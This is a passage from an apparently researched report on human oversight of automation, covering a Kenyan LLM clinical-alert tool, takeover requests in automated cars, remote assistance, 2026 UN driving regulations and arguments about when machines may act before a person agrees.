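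Penda's quality team reviewed the tool's responses in 100 cases, gave 85 of them one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. But Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and in many cases didn't act on correct advice.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with checks that run in the background. Each time a clinician finishes certain parts of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reviews what the clinician has written so far. The clinician then sees one of three signals:

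- A green tick means that the model found no concerns.
- A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose whether to read.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. An early version also had no green tick to show that the check had finished, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

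#### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. The software also checked the other clinicians' records but didn't show them the results, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

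After the first month, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to respond to the alerts. Colleagues coached them, and managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. This table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made errors than those without it:

| Type of error | First month | After the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
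| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. After the campaign began, AI Consult prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits.

Red alerts followed a similar pattern. At first, clinicians with the tool left at least one red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who never saw the alerts. The share later fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. The automatic version checked every visit, but this had little effect on how often red alerts went unresolved until Penda made the tool more reliable and put social pressure on clinicians to respond.

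Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits where the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among those without it. But the clinicians who most often ignored red alerts got slightly worse towards the end.

The physicians judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so the tool may have made visits longer. Eight days later, similar shares of patients said they weren't feeling better, 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it.

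OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers worked for Penda. Roshanov and colleagues had found that the odds of success were about four times as high in trials run by a system's own developers.

The study compared the automatic version with no tool, not with the button, so the case for switching depends mainly on the 60% usage figure and the older reviews.

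#### The later trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, including three of the Penda researchers from the first study, ran a randomised trial at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

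Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

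Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult, but the trial found no clear improvement in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

A 14-day measure can miss some important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) described a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed it. Njeri credited AI Consult and said that on any other day "that child would have just gone home". A few cases like this would matter a lot to the families but hardly change the failure rate among thousands of patients. But one case can't show how often the tool helps this much.

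In the trial, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

These clinicians overrode alerts much less often than the 96% in the older estimates, yet their overrides look harder to defend, probably because AI Consult looks for common problems. In the first study, the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, so a clinician who dismisses such an alert is usually dismissing something worth considering.

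The physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green. In the prescription example, doctors could safely rely on silence but had little reason to comply with an alert. Treatment decisions at Penda were closer to the reverse, because clinicians had more reason to comply with an alert than to rely on a green tick.

Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, especially in the visits it marks green. But better advice may not increase compliance much, since clinicians often did not follow advice that was already good.

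### Fewer, graded and ranked alerts

The obvious remedy for alert fatigue is to give fewer alerts. Roshanov and colleagues cite an estimate that hospitals could eliminate up to a third of the drug interaction alerts that interrupt clinicians, if experts agreed on which ones matter. This would save time but might not restore much trust. In the prescription example, removing a third of the alerts, all of them false, would raise the share of true alerts only from 2% to 3%.

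Using more information about the patient could help more. If the software could pick out a group of patients in whom 1 in 20 prescriptions has the error, about half of the same detector's alerts within that group would be correct. Limiting alerts to that group would miss every error outside it. Van de Velde and colleagues found that making advice more specific to the patient probably improves adherence modestly, by about 6 percentage points in the trial with the best data.

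The system can also indicate how likely it is that something is wrong. Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alert with one that had an extra "maybe" level and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the extra level made pilots respond faster when steering was easy but slower when it was hard. They also cite a 1988 experiment in which graded alerts helped people respond better when their other task was difficult, and a 2002 experiment in which graded alerts made people more accurate at a search task. Grading seems worth trying, but designers can't assume that it will help people who are already busy.

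Under Horvitz's rule for offering help, whether to interrupt someone also depends on how much good or harm the alert would do. When 2% of alerts are true, there are about 50 false alerts for each true one, so interrupting is worthwhile if catching one error does at least 50 times as much good as a needless interruption does harm. Catching a fatal overdose could easily meet that threshold, but catching a missing detail in a patient's notes probably would not.

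AI Consult applies this idea by reserving pop-ups for concerns with a high probability or severity of harm. Penda also loosened its rules for red alerts about incomplete patient histories. The missing details were often reasonable to ask for, but recording all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked.

Neither study tested AI Consult without its ranking, so it's unclear how much the ranking contributed. The ranking also marks many problems with only a yellow bell, which clinicians are free to ignore. In the first study, the physicians found a treatment error in 54% of visits where the final treatment check was yellow.

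## Can people take control back when the system asks?

When an automated system issues a takeover request, a person must resume control within a limited time. People usually can, but some take far longer than others, and a driver may have both hands on the wheel before understanding the traffic. If a driver ignores the request, the car needs a fallback, whereas a doctor who ignores an alert leaves the prescription unchanged.

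FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives a typical case. A level 3 car is driving itself in heavy freeway traffic. Emergency workers are sending everyone off at the exit because of a serious crash ahead. The car's software can't handle this, so it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

### What happens during a takeover request

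The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These control a car's speed and steering on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A request under these rules goes through four steps:

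1. Detecting a limit. The car may know about a "planned event" in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. "Unplanned events" include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a truck.
2. Warning. The car signals that the driver must take over, and shuts off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in displays. Within four seconds, the warning has to get stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
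3. Waiting. The car keeps driving, possibly more slowly, and normally gives the driver at least ten seconds from the start of the warning.
4. Handing over or stopping. If the driver takes control, the system switches off. If not, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which means that it turns on its hazard lights and brakes gently to a stop. It may stop in its own lane or, if it can change lanes safely, on the hard shoulder.

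After a severe failure, the car can start the fourth step immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without asking the driver to take over, since a driver who was watching a film couldn't respond in time. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if avoiding it would require braking of at least 5 metres per second squared.

The driver can also take over without being asked. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, consider an impaired driver who wants to take control from a system that is working properly. They suggest that people should have less authority to take over after a long period of automation. The United Nations rules instead let the driver override the system at any time. This protects an alert driver who has noticed the system make a mistake, but it also lets a drowsy driver take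 over and make a mistake.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, if they were doing something that required looking away from the road, or if the request was only visual. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

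Because experience affects how people respond, the average may not apply to real driving. A participant who has just practised a takeover expects another, while a driver on a real motorway may not have had a request for months.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which 26 people travelling at 70 mph were asked to take back control with no hazard ahead. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some drivers probably chose to take longer, since a person with no reason to hurry may finish the paragraph first. The slowest times therefore show how long people may take after a non-urgent request, but not how fast those drivers could have reacted in an emergency.

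These times measure when drivers start to control the car, not how well they control it. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. Their eye movements also stayed erratic for some time if it had switched off because they were looking away from the road. A system that marks the handover as complete once it detects hands on the wheel could do so half a minute too early.

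The results get worse if the warning never comes. Merat and Louw describe an experiment they published with colleagues in 2019, in which the automation failed without warning. In one drive, participants had to read words on signs above the road, which kept their attention on it. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to resume control and left their lane more often after the failure. They also looked around more erratically, probably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

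This matters for level 3 because, according to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), the person must be ready to respond to "evident" vehicle failures as well as to requests. German law has a similar requirement, and the experiment suggests that drivers who are looking at a screen will be slower to respond.

### Designing for the slowest drivers

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres every second:

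| Time until the driver takes control | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (mean in Zhang and colleagues) | 98 m |
| 6.1 seconds (median while reading in Eriksson and Stanton) | 220 m |
| 10 seconds (normal minimum wait in the lane-keeping rules) | 361 m |
| 26 seconds (slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton) | 939 m |

A designer who looks only at the mean takeover time can set the warning distance too short. For example, a car might detect a closed lane 300 metres ahead and keep its speed while asking the driver to take over. The average driver takes control with about 200 metres left and can brake fairly gently. A driver who was reading typically has 80 metres left and has to brake about as hard as a car can on a dry road. A driver who needs ten seconds takes control 60 metres past the start of the closure.

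The car can deal with this by braking before the driver responds. Stopping from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 163 metres and about nine seconds. With 300 metres available, the car can travel for just under four seconds, or 137 metres, before it has to start braking. To wait the full ten seconds before braking, it needs 524 metres. That is feasible for a motorway exit marked on a map, but a car can't reliably detect a fallen load from that far away.

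If the car waits ten seconds and then brakes for nine, it will stop before the slowest driver in the 2017 experiment would have touched the controls, so the safety of the design no longer depends on that driver. However, a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous, so faster takeovers are still worth pursuing.

A longer warning has drawbacks too. Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers for *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (2017). One of them, Thierry Bellet, argued that if drivers have to rebuild their understanding of the situation before taking over, cars need to leave larger gaps and drive more slowly. The road would then carry less traffic than it does with manual driving, although greater capacity is one of the usual arguments for automation.

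Small experiments are also bad at finding slow drivers. If 1 driver in 100 takes more than ten seconds, an experiment with 26 people has only a 23% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would require about 300 participants. A manufacturer whose cars make 100,000 takeover requests a day would encounter about 1,000 of these slow responses daily.

### Air France Flight 447

An aircraft can't pull over if the pilots need more time. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes it used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Neville Stanton, another researcher whom Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed, said the pilots couldn't tell from the disconnection what the problem was. Their control inputs led the aircraft into a stall, in which the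 wings no longer produce enough lift, and it crashed into the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died.

In the normal mode of this Airbus, computers keep the aircraft within limits that the pilots can't override. After the failure, the flight controls also switched to an alternate mode with less protection, and according to Stanton the pilots didn't realise this. Unlike the controls in a Boeing, those in the Airbus don't move in response to the autopilot or the other pilot, and neither pilot realised that the other was making inputs.

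The officers of the Royal Majesty didn't know that the ship had lost its satellite positioning. The Air France pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but they also needed to know why, which protections remained and which of them was flying. Likewise, a takeover request that consists only of a loud noise and the words "take over" gets a person's attention without helping them understand the situation. The ten seconds a driver has to take over are useful only if they can find out what is ahead.

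It's harder to say whether a better handover would have saved the flight. Clearer information would probably have helped, but the pilots would still have had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

### The cliff-edge argument

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, conclude from decades of such problems that either a person or a machine should control a task, not both. Manufacturers usually automate a bit more of driving whenever the technology allows it. Under what Young and Stanton call the "cliff-edge" principle, manufacturers would instead keep the driver in control until they could go straight to full automation with perfect reliability.

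The reasoning builds on Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem. The more reliable a system is, the less prepared its users are for the failures that remain, so a system that works almost all the time can be more dangerous to supervise than one that often needs help. Donald Norman had argued similarly in 1990 that designers should either improve automation or remove it.

Young and Stanton suggest that, in the meantime, a car could use its adaptive cruise control sensors just to display the gap to the vehicle in front or warn the driver about it. This would help drivers judge the gap, which people find difficult, while leaving them in control. Young and Stanton also suggest that better brake lights might prevent some of the same collisions without any automation.

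Young and Stanton discuss several objections to their principle, including that some partial automation is clearly harmless. Stability control in a car makes corrections that no driver could make, and nobody needs to be ready to take over from it. They accept this for small tasks that involve little conscious thought or exceed human abilities. But the principle then depends on what counts as a whole task. Keeping a car in its lane could be a small task that a machine can safely do alone, or an arbitrary part of the larger task of driving.

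Delaying automated vehicles could also lead to more deaths. Young and Stanton cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, in which introducing automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers saves hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton respond that such figures may leave out the harm from people's difficulties with automation. This is a good response for level 3 cars, because their safety record has to include takeovers that go wrong, but it is a much weaker argument against early use of cars that never need a driver.

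For such cars, "perfect reliability" seems too strict a condition. Human drivers aren't perfect either, and a car that can stop safely on its own doesn't have to handle every situation. A more useful condition is that the system never needs a person to take over within seconds.

In 2023, Young and Stanton expected self-driving machines to need a human to fall back on for several decades. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for limited areas, because driverless taxi fleets already operate in China and the United States, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

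Outside driving, the most important objection is training. Pilots train much more rigorously than drivers, and Young and Stanton concede that this may offset some of the loss of performance, though they would still prefer a design that avoids the problem. They also consider it debatable whether a pilot should fly by hand throughout a long-haul flight. Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study of nuclear crews found no penalty from more automation, which is another reason to doubt that every intermediate arrangement causes trouble.

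The car market has moved slightly in the direction they recommend. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have given up their level 3 systems, though for commercial reasons.

### Asking a distant operator for help

A driverless car may still occasionally need a person's help. Under remote assistance, it sends a request to an operator in a control center. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the operator steers and brakes in real time and has to pay attention continuously. A remote assistant only gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle does the driving.

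In one simulated scenario, a puddle reflects the surrounding buildings. The vehicle detects what might be an obstacle, stops and sends a notification to the operator's workplace. The operator accepts the request, looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras and works out that the obstacle is a puddle. The vehicle can then continue. Two other scenarios involve a blocked lane and a change of route.

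German law requires that a remote operator's help never be time-critical. The vehicle has to put itself into a state of minimal risk without waiting for the operator, so a slow answer delays the passengers but shouldn't endanger them. This removes the main difficulty with takeover requests, which is the need to respond quickly. Removing it is especially important here because the operator can't see the road directly, and each image and command arrives with a delay.

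Schrank and colleagues tested their workplace with 34 people who had the engineering qualifications that German law requires of such operators. Participants handled the scenarios with and without a memory task in which they compared each new item with one from one or two steps earlier. The memory task stood in for other demands on an operator, such as a request from a second vehicle. Even with it, participants understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly.

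The result is encouraging for routine requests, but the experiment was short, and the participants were 23 to 31 years old and mostly keen on the technology. An operator near the end of a night shift might do worse. The memory task also can't fully represent the work of helping several vehicles with different needs.

In a hypothetical example, an operator supervises 20 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes. The operator is then busy for half of every hour on average. If a sudden storm makes all 20 vehicles stop at once, the last one waits 57 minutes before the operator looks at its request. Such a delay could cause harm even without a crash, since a stopped vehicle could be blocking an ambulance.

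The 2016 train collision at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, which Schrank and colleagues mention, shows why an operator's work should be kept free of urgent decisions. A train controller was playing a game on a phone, and two trains collided on a single-track line, killing twelve people. The controller was a safeguard against such collisions, whereas under German law a remote assistant should not be.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

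In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. It issued the rules as both a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own laws, and UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

The rules are not yet fully in effect. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave countries formal notice that they had six months to object to Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of the countries object. The global regulation doesn't automatically change US law, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*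 (2026). China told a UN meeting in January that it was basing national rules on the draft and adding more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish between features that need a "fallback user" to resume control on request and features that don't. If a car has no fallback user, or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself into a safe and controlled state. SAE International proposed guidance in April to clarify what this means. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

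Automated cars also have to deal with police and other road safety officers who expect a driver to follow their instructions. Draft British guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers instructions to pull over, give way or avoid a road. A car with a fallback user may respond by handing control to that person. If there is no fallback user, the manufacturer could arrange for someone to intervene remotely or let the officer drive the car.

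Most of the other requirements apply to the manufacturer. It needs an audited safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, continued monitoring after sale, and equipment in the vehicle that records safety data. It must also present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The UN expects driving at least as good as a competent human's, but Sidley found no quantitative performance thresholds in the draft. Without them, the rules can cover very different vehicles, but two authorities could reach different decisions on similar evidence.

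In cars with a fallback user, the system has to check that the person is ready before it hands over. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for judging where the user has been looking. The proposal divides the relevant area into zones, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display, and allows that a glance at one zone may be enough in some situations. Checking gaze is better than checking for hands on the wheel, but people can look at a mirror without understanding what they see.

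The European Commission also proposed guidance on who should take part in the tests. Participants should resemble the system's likely users, so a manufacturer shouldn't test only its own engineers. This should help reveal slow or confused users. But a related proposal on testing the fallback response removed its references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A representative group that is too small could still miss the 1 driver in 100 who takes more than ten seconds.

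The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, wants the fallback user's role to be clear and consistent between countries. It argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving.

The UN working group lists remote assistance among the topics that the first versions don't address, so countries still have to decide how many driverless cars one operator may supervise and how long a stopped car may wait for an answer.

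## When may a system act before a person agrees?

A car can issue a takeover request and leave the next move to the driver, or it can act first, so that the driver can only object. UN Regulation 171 covers both for assisted driving at SAE level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The original text is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

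Paragraph 5.3.7.2.1.1 sets conditions for starting a "manoeuvre", in which the car at least partly leaves its lane or direction of travel. The car must not have detected that the driver is disengaged, and one of these must also be true:

- The driver has commanded the manoeuvre (driver-initiated).
- The driver has acknowledged what the system intends to do (driver-confirmed).
- The driver has received sufficient notice to react (system-initiated).

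Suppose a car catches up with a slow truck on a motorway. With a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the car stays behind the truck until the driver tells it to overtake. With a driver-confirmed one, it proposes overtaking and stays behind the truck if the driver doesn't answer. With a system-initiated one, it announces that it will overtake and does so if the driver doesn't answer. Driver-confirmed manoeuvres are at level 5 on the ten-level scale, and system-initiated ones are at level 6.

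Under the original text, the car may propose a driver-confirmed manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason. After the driver agrees, the car must check that the reason still exists and that the way is clear.

Changes of speed aren't manoeuvres, and the car already had more freedom to make them. If it detects a speed limit lower than its current maximum, it must reduce that maximum automatically. A manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject the change first, but doesn't have to.

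### From "reserved" to adopted rules

The 2024 text defined the third condition but left most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, marked "reserved". One of the few details it included was that the car should, where possible, inform the driver at least three seconds in advance.

Car makers wanted the missing rules added. ETSC's *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* describes a proposal for such rules from AVERE, which represents electric vehicle manufacturers including Tesla. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, is a road safety group that observes the UN task force on these systems and has opposed the change. Two sets of amendments followed, which the UN calls the 01 and 02 series.

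| Version | Status | System-initiated manoeuvres | Hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since 22 September 2024 | Rules left blank | No |
| 01 series | Binding since 26 September 2025 | On motorways, with hands on the wheel | On motorways, but not in combination with system-initiated manoeuvres |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026 | On motorways with hands off, and on all roads with hands on | On motorways |

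The United Nations (2025) confirmed the date for the 01 series after no country objected within six months. ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) details what the series allows. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the 02 series, and ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains its road types. If countries again get six months to object, the 02 series is unlikely to be binding before 2027.

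GlobalAutoRegs also lists an amendment, adopted by 41 votes to none, that deleted references to system-initiated manoeuvres because people might misinterpret them. The amendment presumably applies to the original version, where readers could mistake a condition with no supporting rules for permission.

Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, puts the minimum notice in the 01 series at three seconds before the car moves sideways, with a continuous visual signal and a sound or vibration. A car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres in that time. Three seconds is barely longer than the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, though a driver who is already watching the road should need less. The driver can still override the system after the car has started to move. In the original text, the driver does this by turning the wheel, which must not take more than 50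 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

The boundary between road types is also changing. Under a 2026 proposal, cars would not have to ask drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like roads" at speeds up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026)). A later GlobalAutoRegs entry, also titled *UN R171* (2026), defines such a road as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level. When experts discussed the idea in May, China objected that it didn't fit the Chinese road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026)).

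### Checking that the driver could object

Notice is useful only to a driver who is paying attention, so the car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The original text sets these limits for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Made the request stronger, with a sound or vibration |
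| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Started bringing itself to a safe stop |

These are the latest permitted times, and a manufacturer can make the car respond sooner. At 130 km/h, a car that used all 18 seconds would travel 650 metres before it began to stop. The car must not start a manoeuvre while any of these warnings is active. If the camera temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking, the car must not leave its lane.

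If a driver takes both hands off the wheel, the car must request within 5 seconds that they put them back, or within 10 seconds if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Hands-off driving removes this request in certain conditions and relies more on the gaze camera to monitor the driver's attention.

Under the original rules, a driver who has looked away can count as attentive again after looking at a relevant area for as little as a fifth of a second. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count. Manufacturers must also deal with drivers who keep glancing away. However, according to the regulation's introduction, the monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

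### Responsibility and the missing evidence

The driver remains responsible whether the driver or the car starts the manoeuvre. If the car starts it, the system must be designed with the aim of following national traffic rules, but UNECE recognised that this might not be fully achievable because the rules vary widely between countries. The driver's continued involvement is supposed to compensate for this. A driver on a motorway might therefore have three seconds to notice that the car is about to overtake where overtaking is illegal.

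In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) objected that drivers would be responsible for collisions in manoeuvres they hadn't made. After the UN working party endorsed the 02 series in January 2026, ETSC added that drivers become less attentive as systems improve, that looking at the road doesn't prove readiness, and that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving assisted driving. The lack of an agency is the easiest of these problems to fix. The objection about attention agrees with laboratory research on complacency, though that research is less consistent for cars and professional crews.

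Governments at the same meeting also had doubts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. The task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses and isn't meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one.

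That explains why the amendments are so frequent, but it doesn't answer China's question. A regulator who adds hands-off overtaking to a system needs to know how drivers cope with hands-on overtaking. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations, which suggests it didn't have much. However, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had said in January 2025 that the 01 series added the technical requirements needed to make these features safe (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025)). The Dutch and British representatives were also among those asking for more data before anyone combined the two features.

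### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

One system already goes beyond these rules. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave provisional approval to Tesla's FSD Supervised, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). RDW says that drivers remain responsible and, though they don't have to hold the wheel, must be able to take it immediately.

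This approval uses an EU procedure that exempts new technology from existing requirements. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* criticises the decision because it would allow hands-off driving combined with system-initiated manoeuvres in cities and on rural roads. Even the 02 series requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel there.

RDW has more evidence than the UN working party seems to have had. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 RDW test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

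This is encouraging, but 24 million kilometres is a short distance for measuring serious crashes. At five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate in the safer European countries, ordinary drivers would average 0.12 deaths over that distance, and a system several times as dangerous would probably also have caused none. Zero "relevant incidents" is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 8 million kilometres, and RDW doesn't define the term in its explanation. ETSC also cites a Reuters report from June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it checked Tesla's data and analysis independently.

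EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to extend the approval to the whole Union (ETSC's *Q&A*, 2026). France will vote in favour (Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026). Seven EU countries already allow the system (AUTO BILD's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?*). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first (Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026).

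### Inagaki's argument for machine authority

Billings wanted the human to remain in command. Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies human-machine systems, has argued since the 1990s that this rule can't be absolute. If a person can't decide and act in time, giving them the final say is in effect a choice to do nothing.

Inagaki's main example was an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed the pilot should stop, and above it the pilot should continue because too little runway is left to stop. A failure well below that speed leaves time to think, but just below it the pilot may have about a second to recognise the failure, decide and start braking. Inagaki modelled the decision with probabilities and found that authority should shift between the pilot and the computer depending on the situation, and that the computer should sometimes be able to take it without asking the pilot.

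Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps into the road. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop. The time budget for a decision is the distance to the pedestrian minus those 12 metres, divided by the speed. Assume that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning, and that the car needs 0.3 seconds to start braking by itself.

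| Distance to pedestrian | Time left for a decision | If the car warns the driver | If the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.5 s | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 35 m | 1.7 s | Stops with 2 m to spare | Stops in time |
| 20 m | 0.6 s | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| 10 m | None | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h |

The driver can keep the decision when the car is 60 metres from a pedestrian, but at 20 metres asking permission is useless because the car would reach the pedestrian before the driver could answer.

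Because the machine might be wrong, Horvitz's threshold for acting without being asked applies here too. If hitting a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real pedestrian is above 1 in 51 (about 2%). But a car that braked at a 2% chance would mostly brake for nothing, and its owner would soon switch the function off. Designers therefore have good reason to wait until the evidence is strong or the time has nearly run out, by which point most attentive drivers will have braked anyway.

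Inagaki's argument gives very little support to system-initiated overtaking. Suppose the car slows to 90 km/h behind the truck and waits five seconds for the driver to agree before returning to 130. It loses about 56 metres, or 1.5 seconds of travel at 130 km/h. There is no emergency, so the only reasons for the system to act first are convenience and the possibility that drivers who have to confirm every lane change will start confirming them without looking. The second is a reasonable concern, but somebody would have to measure it.

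The same regulation covers a situation where there is a much better case for letting the system act on its own, because the driver is unable to agree. If the driver doesn't respond to the warnings, the car stops by itself. On a motorway, a car with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane first, where this is possible and safe.

Inagaki also suggested adding a level between 6 and 7 to the ten-level scale. At this level, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and acts immediately, leaving no time for a veto. The announcement is meant to prevent an automation surprise, so that a driver who feels the brakes engage doesn't fight them.

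### Protections pilots can and cannot override

A system with authority to act may still have to yield if the person resists. Researchers call a limit that the person can't exceed "hard protection", and one that the person can overpower "soft protection". Regulation 171 requires soft protection, since the driver can always steer or brake.

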